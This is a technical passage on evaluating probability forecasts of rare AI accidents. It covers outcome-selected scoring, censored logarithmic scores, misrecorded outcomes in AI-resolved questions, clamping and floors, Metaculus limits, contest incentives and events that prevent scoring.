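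If forecasts are scored only on the disasters that happened, the logarithmic penalty is always −ln *p*, so the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose model C reports 99% for every question in the A and B example. C's penalty is 0.01 nats on each event that happens, while A's is 6.9. Over all the questions, however, C's average penalty is about 580 times A's.

A milder version of the same mistake is to count disasters more heavily because they matter more. If the scorer multiplies the penalty by *W* whenever the event happens, the forecaster's expected penalty is −*Wq* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and the report that minimises it is

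*Wq* / (*Wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *W* = 1,000, someone who believes an event has a 0.1% chance gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The weight functions discussed earlier apply to users' decision thresholds instead, and they leave the score proper.

Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrated it with a simulation. Forecasters had to predict the sum of a signal and unpredictable noise, and the noise contributed two thirds of the variance. One forecaster saw the signal and gave the correct distribution. Another didn't see it and always gave the long-run distribution. An "extremist" saw the signal but shifted every forecast up by 2.5 times the overall standard deviation of the outcomes. For a continuous quantity like this,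 the logarithmic penalty is minus the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome.

| Forecaster | Average penalty, all cases (nats) | Average penalty, highest 5% of outcomes only (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

This happens because an outcome usually gets into the highest 5% partly through unpredictable noise. The average outcome in that group is about 2.1, while the centres of the correct forecasts for those cases average about 0.7. The correct forecasts are therefore too low by 1.4, whereas the extremist's are too high by only 1.1. When the signal was much stronger than the noise, the correct forecaster won even on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, which probably include most accidents with new technology.

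The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation over 106 quarters, from 1985 to mid-2011. The best model overall had coefficients and uncertainty that changed over time. Its average penalty for forecasts of growth in the current quarter was 0.83 nats, against 1.04 for a simple baseline with fixed coefficients. But in the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the baseline did better, with an average penalty of 1.63 nats against 2.02.

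Of the four models for inflation, one that also used growth, unemployment and interest rates ranked last when scored on all quarters, with a penalty of 0.24. It ranked first, with a penalty of 0.42, when scored only on the quarters of highest inflation. On those quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which would be very strange if true. Over all quarters, they predicted inflation better for the current quarter.

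Lerch and colleagues also discuss Denrell and Fang's study of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, which found that those who were best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Someone who correctly predicted a disaster may have understood something that others missed, or may predict disasters all the time. We can only tell which by checking their other forecasts.

Selecting questions by the forecast is harmless, unlike selecting them by the outcome. A researcher can examine every event to which a model gave a probability below 1%, because an honest forecaster's probabilities should be as reliable in that group as in any other.

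### Scores that focus on a region

People can still have good reasons to care more about some outcomes than others. Suppose forecasters give a probability for each possible number of deaths in an AI accident, and a regulator cares only about accidents that kill more than 50 people. A forecaster could earn a good overall score by distinguishing accidents with no deaths from accidents with one or two. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a data centre whose electrical load is normal 95% of the time and surges for the other 5%. Accurate forecasts of the normal periods can hide a complete failure to predict the surges.

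Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, explain why one can't just apply the logarithmic score to outcomes in the region of interest and give zero to the rest. They compare a bell curve with a Student-t distribution, which has the same variance but gives more probability to extreme values. The Student-t curve is higher everywhere below about −2.5. If only outcomes below −2.5 count, the bell curve can never score higher than the Student-t, even if the data come from the bell curve.

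Their remedy is the censored logarithmic score, which they published in final form in 2011 in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*. Let *f*(*y*) be the probability (or the height of the probability curve) that the forecaster gave to the outcome *y*, and let *F* be the total probability the forecaster gave to the region of interest. The penalty is

−ln *f*(*y*) if the outcome is in the region, and −ln(1 − *F*) if it is not.

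In the regulator's case, an accident with 80 deaths would bring a penalty based on the probability the forecaster gave to exactly 80. Every outcome with 50 deaths or fewer would bring the same penalty, based only on the forecaster's total probability for that range. Because these outcomes are still scored, forecasters are still penalized for exaggerating the danger. The score is proper, and in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues it restored the correct ranking, with 0.16 for the correct distribution, 0.20 for the long-run one and 2.2 for the extremist.

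de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, illustrate what the censored score ignores. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws silver. Jim believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue. His friend Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Under the ordinary logarithmic score Pam does better by an average of 0.20 nats, mostly because she is right about the blue balls. If only winning the car matters, the censored score treats orange and blue as the same outcome. Jim then has no excess penalty, because he has the chance of silver exactly right, and Pam has an excess of 0.07 nats.

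Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional score, which compares the shapes of the forecasts inside the region but ignores the total probability each gives to it. This score could not tell A and B apart. Given that an accident has happened, both assign it a probability of 1, so their conditional penalties are always equal.

The censored score doesn't help with A and B either. A yes-or-no question has only one outcome outside the region, "no accident", so there is nothing to merge and the censored score equals the ordinary logarithmic score. Region weighting is useful when forecasters describe how bad an accident might be, but showing that B's probability is too low still takes 11 occurrences.

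*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses the censored score to judge each tail separately. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a remedy for single-number forecasts, a case for which Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious solution.

### What the focus costs

A region-weighted score discards information, which can reduce a test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference). Neyman and Pearson proved that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the likelihoods of all the data, which is essentially what the ordinary logarithmic score does. Lerch and colleagues simulated such a comparison with only five outcomes expected in the region, and the ordinary score had much more power than the weighted ones at extreme thresholds.

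They then tried a setting designed to favour the weighted scores, in which neither forecast was exactly right and the two differed only above zero. With 100 observations from a distribution prone to extreme values, the better forecast was the one that gave such values more probability. As the threshold rose, the weighted tests chose that forecast less often. Tests using the censored score chose the worse forecast more often. At high thresholds, there were usually no outcomes above the threshold, so the forecast that gave that region less probability scored better, just as B beats A when no events occur.

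Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that these simulations miss the purpose of weighting, which is to find a forecast that is good in the region even if it is poor elsewhere. They simulated two forecasts that were equally wrong overall, but one was correct for all positive values. Ordinary scores favoured this forecast only about 2.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance, while weighted scores could detect its advantage. They also proved that, among tests based on scores that depend only on the region, the one using the censored logarithmic score is the most powerful for a one-sided comparison.

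One real example compares two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns. Over 1,525 days the models were about equally good, with a test statistic of −0.39, where a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. For the 30% of days with the largest losses, the model that allowed for lopsided returns did significantly better on the censored score, with a statistic of 2.38.

Both sides seem to be right about different questions. Weighting helps when a forecaster's skill differs between regions and the region of interest contains many outcomes, as it did with about 460 days of losses at Deutsche Bank. In Holzmann and Klar's own simulations, the power of the conditional score falls to zero as the threshold rises and fewer outcomes lie beyond it. For catastrophes, there are usually few or no such outcomes to test on.

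### A clean record and a claim of one in a million

Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each had been 1%, the probability of seeing none would have been about 5%. The record is therefore fair evidence that the average chance is below 1%, but 1% is still 10,000 times the model's figure. Ruling out chances above one in a million by the same standard would take about three million events, none of which happened, so people look for ways to test such forecasts without waiting for the outcomes.

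Over the 300 questions where the event didn't happen, the new model scores 3.0 nats higher than a rival that assigned 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 20. It beats model A, which assigned 0.1%, by 0.30 nats, a ratio of 1.35, and model B by 0.03 nats. Someone who had thought A and the new model equally likely to be right should now give the new model a 57% chance.

A record with one event would be far more informative. If the claim of one in a million were right, the chance of at least one event among the 300 would be 0.03%, so a single event would be strong evidence against the claim, provided it was not a recording error.

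## What happens when outcomes are misrecorded or the penalty is capped?

Suppose the person recording the outcomes of those 300 questions writes "yes" instead of "no" 1% of the time. Even if none of the events happens, about three questions will be recorded as "yes", and the chance of at least one is 95%. A recorded "yes" is then almost no evidence against the claim of one in a million, but the model still receives a penalty of 13.8 nats for each.

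Researchers call misrecorded outcomes label noise. It does limited harm in a test about elections, where most recorded wins and most recorded losses are correct. But in a test about rare events, nearly all the recorded occurrences can be mistakes.

### The best report when the record has errors

Let *h* be the probability that the record of an outcome is wrong, whether or not the event happened. A "yes" gets into the record if the event happens and the recorder gets it right, which has probability *q*(1 − *h*), or if it doesn't happen and the recorder gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − *q*)*h*. Together these come to

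*h* + (1 − 2*h*)*q*.

The penalty depends on what is recorded, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened, rather than its true probability *q*. Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *h*, the chance that a non-event is recorded as an event, is 1%. The best report is then 1.01%, about a hundred times *q*. It receives an average penalty of 0.056 nats per question, compared with 0.093 for an honest report of *q*. If the records were perfect, the honest report's average penalty would be only 0.001 nats.

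The logarithmic score is still strictly proper here, but for forecasts of the recorded outcome rather than the actual one. Such forecasts are little help to someone deciding on a precaution. If the real chance of a $1 billion accident is one in a million and the forecaster reports 1%, the user from the earlier example will pay $100,000 to prevent an expected $1,000 of damage. In principle the user could recover *q* by subtracting *h* from the report and dividing by 1 − 2*h*. But if their estimate of *h* is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the result will be off by about as much, which is ten times a true chance of 1 in 10,000.

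Misrecorded outcomes can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier comparison, model A gave 0.1% and model B gave 0.01%. Suppose this time that B is right. Over 1,000 questions with perfect records, B would lead by 0.67 nats on average. With 1% of the records wrong, A would lead by 22 nats, because about ten events would be falsely recorded as having occurred, and each would add 2.3 nats more to B's penalty than to A's. An error rate of about 0.03%, or three wrong records in 10,000, would make their average scores equal.

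Of the two kinds of recording error, only false yeses do this damage. If *a* is the chance of recording a "yes" for an event that didn't happen and *b* is the chance of missing one that did, the best report is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*, where *q* is the event's true probability. A false-yes rate of 1% adds about one percentage point to the best report. Missing 20% of real accidents lowers it by only a fifth, so reporting *q* itself barely reduces the expected score.

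The false-yes rate probably varies a lot between questions. A recorder is unlikely to report 51 deaths by mistake, but people could dispute whether an AI system *caused* the deaths, or whether the damage came to $1.1 billion or $0.9 billion. A forecaster who can guess which questions the recorder will get wrong has an advantage unrelated to skill at predicting accidents.

### How often are the records wrong?

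Paleka and colleagues give an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an AI system resolves by searching the web. They add that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial resolutions. The 1–5% figure comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an earlier paper by Paleka and six co-authors, who generated forecasting questions from news articles and had a model with internet access look up the answers. The model was right more than 95% of the time. Half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online, which left the researchers unsure of the right answer. Because of this noise, the researchers chose the Brier score over the logarithmic score.

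That choice limits the harm from each wrong record, but it doesn't make an honest report the best one again. Under any strictly proper score, the expected penalty is lowest when the report equals the chance of a recorded "yes", so the best report under the Brier score is also 1.01%. In the example with A and B, the Brier score also ranks A first when 1% of records are wrong. But the expected Brier penalty for an honest report of 1 in 10,000 is only 0.0001 higher than for the best report, a difference that would hardly show in an average over many kinds of questions.

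A more recent figure is no lower. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them a few months later. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth, based on Opus 4.5, settled any disagreements. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors: one "yes" that should have been "no", one "no" that should have been "yes", and two answers to questions that should have been annulled (declared void). From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

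The one false "yes" matters most for rare events. The same statistical method gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 5% for false yeses alone. Even the low end is several times the 0.03% that was enough to bring A level with B.

Agents built on the same model make similar mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three agents that each made independent errors 5% of the time would all agree on a wrong answer only once in 8,000 questions. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from Google searches without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

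Annulments can also bias the record. One of the three questions the expert annulled depended on US government data that officials had stopped collecting during a shutdown. A serious accident could interrupt record-keeping in the same way, or start a dispute about its cause that nobody settles in time. If half of all accidents led to an annulled question and quiet years never did, the best report would be about half the true chance. *Consistency Checks* discarded 2,095 of 4,762 questions because the model either couldn't resolve them or gave an answer that contradicted the original article. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner answers, but the events in the remaining questions may be more or less frequent than those in the original set.

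### Clamping

Some forecasters deal with misrecorded outcomes by never giving a probability below, say, 2% or above 98%. Paleka and colleagues call this clamping and proved it beats honest reporting under the logarithmic score even when few questions have extreme probabilities. In their model, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each outcome is misrecorded with the same probability *h*.

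An honest forecaster's average penalty is then exactly ½ + *h*. A second forecaster knows the same probabilities but raises any below *t* to *t* and lowers any above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. This forecaster's average penalty is

½ + *h* − *t*(1 + 2*h*) − ln(1 − *t*).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best limit, *t* = 2*h*/(1 + 2*h*).

This limit can also be derived without calculus. The questions with true probabilities below *t* have an average probability of *t*/2, so their recorded frequency is *h* + (1 − 2*h*)*t*/2. The clamped forecaster gives all of them the probability *t*, and a single probability for many questions scores best when it equals their recorded frequency. Setting *t* equal to that frequency and solving for *t* gives the same limit.

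With 1% of the records wrong, the best limit is 1.96%, and with 5% wrong it is 9.1%. The improvement over honesty, 2*h* − ln(1 + 2*h*), is positive for any error rate *h* above zero, but it's small. With 1% wrong it is 0.0002 nats per question out of an average penalty of 0.51, and with 5% wrong it is 0.0047 out of 0.55. Only about 4% of the questions are extreme enough for a limit of 1.96% to affect them. In a test made up entirely of 1-in-10,000 events, with 1% of the records wrong, honesty adds 0.037 nats per question to the average penalty, nearly 190 times as much as in the original test.

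Reporting *h* + (1 − 2*h*)*q* for every question is a better response to noise than clamping, and would gain about twice as much at an error rate of 1%. Clamping is simpler, but it gives every event with a chance below the limit the same probability, so a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million would both appear as 1.96%.

Paleka and colleagues do not propose a better score, because a better score would depend on how errors arise in a particular data set. They make the strong assumption that both kinds of error are equally common. For rare events, the result depends almost entirely on one kind, events recorded as having happened when they did not.

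### Checking the record or correcting the score

The most direct remedy is to check the outcomes. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, checking took a person an average of 13 minutes per question, so a test of 1,000 questions would take 217 hours. But if the events are rare, checking only the recorded yeses gives most of the benefit. With a false-yes rate of 1%, there would be about ten recorded yeses, which would take roughly two hours to check. Any missed accidents would still be recorded as noes. They barely change the best report, though each one removes some scarce evidence, and a web search would not find accidents that a company has concealed anyway.

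Checking only the yeses doesn't create the forecaster's dilemma, because every question still counts towards the score. But the choice of which records to check shouldn't depend on the forecasts. Suppose the scorer checks a recorded "yes" only if the forecaster reported less than 1%, because those cases are surprising. A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% can then report just under 1% to get false yeses corrected. With 1% of the records wrong, the average penalty would be about 0.10 nats, compared with 0.14 for honestly reporting 2%.

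If nobody can check the records, someone who knows the error rate *h* can build it into the score. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the general method of passing the forecast through the same noise as the outcome before scoring it. For a yes-or-no event, this means replacing *p* with *h* + (1 − 2*h*)*p* in the logarithmic score. If *h* is right, honest reporting again gives the best expected score. The penalty is also capped, because a report of zero is scored as *h*. If *h* is 1%, the penalty for a recorded "yes" cannot exceed 4.6 nats.

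However, the corrected score gives the forecaster very little reason to be careful about small probabilities. With perfect records, reporting one in a million when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 adds 0.00036 nats to the average penalty. Under the corrected score with *h* at 1%, it adds about 0.0000005, less than a seven-hundredth as much. The method also depends on getting *h* right. If the scorer assumes 1% but the real rate is 0.5%, the best report is zero for every event with a chance below about 0.5%. If the real rate is 2%, the best report for a 1-in-10,000 event is about 1%, so much of the original problem remains.

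In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) construct a score for noisy outcomes whose average matches the score the forecaster would have received on the true outcomes. It remains strictly proper, and the false-yes rate and the miss rate can differ as long as they don't add up to 1. For example, a recorder who always wrote "no" would have a false-yes rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, and the record would contain no information about the true outcomes.

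For two outcomes with the same error rate, one can find such a score by solving two equations. If *L*₁ is the ordinary logarithmic penalty when the event happens and *L*₀ the penalty when it doesn't, the corrected penalties are

((1 − *h*)*L*₁ − *hL*₀)/(1 − 2*h*) for a recorded "yes", and ((1 − *h*)*L*₀ − *hL*₁)/(1 − 2*h*) for a recorded "no".

At an error rate of 1%, the corrected penalty for a report of 1 in 10,000 is 9.30 nats when a "yes" is recorded and −0.094 nats when a "no" is recorded. The negative penalty is a small reward, and on average these rewards offset the penalties from false yeses. If the report is correct, the average penalty is 0.001 nats, the same as with perfect records.

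Liu and Chen's correction keeps the full incentive to report small probabilities honestly, but it makes the results vary much more by chance. If model A is right, showing its lead over B with 1% of the records wrong would take about 122,000 questions, instead of the earlier 11,000. Where checking is possible, spending two hours checking yeses would be a far better use of effort.

### Clipping, floors and smoothing

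Many scorers cap the penalty because a computer can't average infinite penalties and because a cap reduces the harm from a single outcome wrongly recorded as "yes". Three common ways of capping it look almost identical in code, but they have different effects on which probability is best to report.

One way to cap the penalty is to clip the report. If the range is 0.1% to 99.9%, the scorer treats any report below 0.1% as 0.1% and any report above 99.9% as 99.9%, so the largest penalty is 6.9 nats. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used this range when training language models. The clipped score is still proper, because 0.1% is the best available number for anyone who believes the chance is lower, but it is not strictly proper, because all reports from zero to 0.1% receive the same penalty. Clipping therefore gives A and B the same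 score on every question, however long the test.

The second method keeps the report unchanged but puts a floor under the probability used to score the outcome that occurred. If the reported probability of that outcome is below 0.001, the scorer uses 0.001. The largest penalty is again 6.9 nats, but a forecaster can now lower its expected penalty by misreporting its belief. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training language models to search for evidence and make forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.05% chance. If the event happens, the penalty is 6.9 nats whether the forecaster reported 0.05% or zero, because the floor applies to both. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0005 nats for reporting 0.05% and zero for reporting zero, so the forecaster does better by reporting zero.

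The problem extends above the floor. Call the floor ε and suppose the belief *q* is larger than ε but still small. A report of zero has an expected penalty of −*q* ln ε. An honest report has an expected penalty of −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and the second part is very nearly *q*. Zero is therefore the better report when

−ln ε < −ln *q* + 1, or *q* < *e*ε,

where *e* is about 2.72. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster does better by reporting zero for any event with a chance below about 0.27%. For a belief of 0.2%, the expected penalty is 0.0138 nats for reporting zero and 0.0144 for reporting honestly. The advantage is never more than about 0.001 nats per question, but it always points the same way, towards calling rare disasters impossible.

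Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor, for their main experiments. They included the logarithmic score only in a comparison of training methods.

The third method is smoothing, which mixes a small constant into every report. For example, the scorer might replace the reported probability *p* with 0.001 + 0.998*p* and apply the logarithmic score to the result. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* then has to report (*q* − 0.001)/0.998 to be scored on *q*. Someone who believes 0.2% should therefore report about 0.1%, and someone who believes anything below 0.1% should report zero.

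Smoothing uses the same formula as the correction for label noise, with an assumed error rate of 0.1%. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual probabilities when exactly 0.1% of outcomes are misrecorded, but by understating the probabilities of rare events when the records have no errors.

### A limit that keeps honesty best

A floor fails because it changes the penalty after a miss without a matching change to the penalty for quiet years. Limiting the weight function instead changes both penalties together. The logarithmic weight at a threshold *c*, 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. To stop this growth, one can replace the first *c* with ε whenever *c* is smaller than ε, then recalculate both penalties from the new weights.

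For reports of at least ε, the penalty is still −ln *p* if the event happens. If it doesn't, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*) minus a constant of about ε/2. For reports below ε, the penalties are

−ln ε + 1 − *p*/ε if the event happens, and (−ln(1 − *p*) − *p*)/ε if it does not.

The largest penalty for a miss is 1 − ln ε, which is 7.9 nats when ε is 0.001. The score is strictly proper because every threshold still has a positive weight. A report of 100% can receive an infinite penalty if the event does not happen, but the same change at the other end of the scale would prevent that. The table compares this score with the three other methods, all with a limit of 0.1% and all outcomes recorded correctly.

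| Method | Largest penalty for a miss (nats) | Best report for a belief of 0.05% | Best report for a belief of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the report | 6.9 | Anything from 0 to 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Floor under the actual outcome's probability | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing | 6.9 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Limiting the weights | 7.9 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Parulekar and Liu use the same idea in their shifted-power loss.

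A strictly proper score guarantees only that honest reports have the best expected score, and the margin can be tiny. Below ε, the new score behaves like the Brier score multiplied by 1/(2ε), or 500 when ε is 0.001. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero would lose just one nat over 200,000 questions. If ε were 1 in 100,000 instead, the same false report would lose 47 times as much, and the largest penalty would rise only to 12.5 nats. It therefore makes sense to set ε well below the lowest threshold at which anyone will act on the forecast. Setting it at 0.1% removes most of the incentive for careful forecasts below that level.

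Capping the penalty doesn't solve the problem of misrecorded outcomes either. If 1% of outcomes are misrecorded and ε is 0.001, the best report for a 1-in-10,000 event is still 1.01%. Reporting the true probability worsens the expected score by 0.023 nats per question, compared with 0.037 without the cap.

### Limits on a forecasting platform

The forecasting website Metaculus instructs users to enter a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% for a yes-or-no question, which limits the penalty before any forecast is scored. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* lists the worst possible results as −897 for the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with 50%, and −691 for the Peer score, which compares it with other people's forecasts. Both correspond to a logarithmic penalty of 6.9 nats, on different scales.

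Metaculus's 0.1% minimum hardly matters for most of its questions, but it rules out the earlier rough estimate of 1 in 2,500, or 0.04%, for the chance that one AI system causes a serious accident in one year. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million has to overstate it a thousandfold. Because the site limits the forecast itself, a reader who sees 0.1% can't tell which of these probabilities the forecaster believes.

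For questions about quantities, such as a price, Metaculus adds a constant of 0.01 to the height of the forecaster's probability curve. It describes the result as a proper score, which is right if forecasters choose the curve they want after the addition. If they submit their beliefs and the site then adds the constant, it is smoothing. With the question's range scaled to a length of 1, the best curve to submit would then be 1.01 times the belief minus 0.01, and zero wherever the belief is below about 0.0099. The distortion is small in the middle of the range and proportionally largest for the outcomes a forecaster considers least likely.

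Metaculus also rejects numerical forecasts that put little or no probability inside the question's range, according to *FutureEval spring results*, its account of an early 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. This prevents enormous penalties, but Metaculus acknowledges that it also means bots aren't penalized for their worst numerical forecasts. Counting the rejected forecasts would give a better idea of how often a bot makes such mistakes.

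Many bot makers set tighter limits of their own. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners said they capped their bots' forecasts at a maximum and minimum. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a correlation of 0.48 between capping and score among winners. It suggests that one confident mistake, caused by a misread question or old news, can erase a season's gains. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the survey for spring 2026, found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 41 bots. The first result covered only winners, and each survey tested many features at once, so the surveys give little reason to think that capping helps in general.

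A bot can apply a cap of this kind and still report honestly. Suppose it misreads one question in 200, and events happen on about 30% of the questions it misreads, which is roughly the usual rate on Metaculus. If its reasoning gives 0.01%, it should report about 0.16%, because the event may well happen if the bot has misunderstood the question. The algebra resembles that of label noise, but here the error is the bot's own, and allowing for it makes the forecast more accurate. The right allowance depends on the questions. In a test entirely about freak accidents, a bot that confused one accident with another would usually still be forecasting a very unlikely event, so a cap based on ordinary questions would be much too high.

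Anyone who keeps a limit should at least publish it, along with the number of reports each forecaster made at or beyond it. These figures show how much of the test could distinguish between forecasters, though they don't correct the scores. If two models' reports are at or beyond a limit of 0.1% on the same 900 of 1,000 questions, the whole difference between their scores comes from the other 100. Storing the original reports lets someone score them again with a lower limit. Those reports should be treated with caution, because the original scoring gave no incentive to choose carefully between 0.05% and one in a million when both received the same penalty.

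## When does a proper score stop rewarding honesty?

Even with perfect records and no cap on the penalty, the logarithmic score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares only about its expected score, someone applies the penalty whatever happens, and the report doesn't change the probability of the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy's 1956 paper stated the last condition explicitly, assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event", and most later work has assumed the same. Forecasts of AI disasters can violate all three conditions.

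### Prizes for rank

Few organisations pay forecasters by their scores. Most run contests in which only the best-ranked forecasters win anything. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two contestants who forecast a single event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects the other to report 90%. An honest report of 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which this contestant thinks has a 20% chance. A report of 95% wins if the event happens, which the contestant thinks has an 80% chance. Real contestants think this way too. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on US college basketball, modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

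Paleka and colleagues show that an honest forecaster can be almost sure to lose a long contest. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. A second coin has a 2/3 chance of heads on every toss if the first lands heads, and a 1/3 chance if the first lands tails. Contestants forecast all the tosses of the second coin in advance. The honest forecast for each toss is 50%, but one rival always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The table gives their expected penalties per toss.

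| Forecast of heads | If the hidden coin landed heads (nats) | If it landed tails (nats) | Average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but finishes second in almost every long contest. It wins 14% of the time with ten tosses and about 4% with a hundred. If it could revise its forecast after each toss, its total penalty would never exceed the winner's by more than 0.69 nats, but it still couldn't win outright.

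In a test of language models, the hidden coin could be an election. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. If the model treats one presidential result as certain, it has about an even chance of an excellent score. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a test includes many models with different biases, the top one was probably overconfident about something and happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models on several separate periods, because a lucky guess about one election doesn't help with the next.

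Contestants have an easier trick when events are rare. Suppose five contestants all believe that each of 100 independent accidents has a 0.1% chance of happening. If all report honestly, they tie, and each has a 20% chance of the prize. If one reports zero for every accident while the others stay honest, that contestant wins whenever no accident happens, which is about 90% of the time. Otherwise the contestant's penalty is infinite, but that is no worse than coming second, because only the winner gets a prize.

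Once all five contestants report zero, none of them gains by returning to honesty. A lone honest contestant would win only if an accident happened, and that 9.5% chance is worse than a fifth share in a tie. With eleven or more contestants, an equal share is worth less than 9.5%, so someone gains by reporting a probability above zero. If several try this, the best report is about 1%, because a year with any accidents will usually have only one in 100 questions. A crowded contest can therefore reward both reports of zero and reports ten times too high.

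*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a contest with five questions about quantities, 30 other participants and prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the correct probabilities won a prize 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of the forecasts. The gain from distorting a single question had mostly disappeared once the contest had about ten questions. With rare events it would take far more questions, because ten will usually contain no occurrences.

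Adding more questions doesn't always make honesty the best strategy, either. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proved that under the Brier score a contestant who is far better than the rest should hedge. Suppose the leader can predict each event with a 90% chance of being right, and the rivals answer 50% to everything. If the leader reports 90% for each outcome it expects, it beats them when more than 70% of those outcomes happen, but reporting 70% lowers that threshold to 60%. The advantage is small, because in contests of 32 events the honest leader would lose fewer than one in a thousand. But a leader who believes an accident has a chance of one in a million has the same reason to report a probability closer to its rivals' 1%.

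Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by lottery. Scores are scaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each of *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organiser subtracts the average score of the others from the contestant's score and adds 1/*n* of the result to that chance. The contestant's chance of winning is then a strictly proper score, so reporting honestly gives the best chance. They also proved that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly best.

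In a lottery among *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, it almost always picks the best forecaster, but the events must be independent, and AI accidents with a common cause are not. Both versions also need a score with upper and lower limits. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy can always favour the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score.

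The Brier score satisfies the requirement but gives very little incentive for honesty near zero. In a two-person lottery on one event, a contestant who believes the probability is 0.1% raises their chance of winning by only one in two million if they report that instead of zero. The logarithmic score with limited weights from the previous section would also satisfy the requirement if the scorer limited the weights at both ends and rescaled the penalties. With a limit of 0.1%, the same honest report would raise the chance of winning by about one in 30,000.

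### Events that prevent scoring

A contest also stops rewarding honesty if the event would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If the event is human extinction, a forecaster will never be penalized for having given it a low probability. The expected penalty is then −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster believes and *p* is the one they report. This is lowest at *p* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes.

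Most disasters would leave some chance, *s*, that somebody applies the penalty. The expected penalty is then −*sq* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and the best report is

*sq* / (*sq* + 1 − *q*).

This is the formula from the forecaster's dilemma, with *s* in place of the extra weight *W*. If *s* is 0.1, someone who believes the chance is 1% should report about 0.1%. The annulled questions in the previous section are another example, with *s* equal to one half.

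The formula gives the probability of the event, assuming that someone will score the forecast. The blog post *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* reaches the same result for betting. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels all bets and returns the money. The contract is worth 60 cents instead of 50, because three of the five remaining rolls win. The post suggests that the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi have no market on human extinction because everyone would buy "no".

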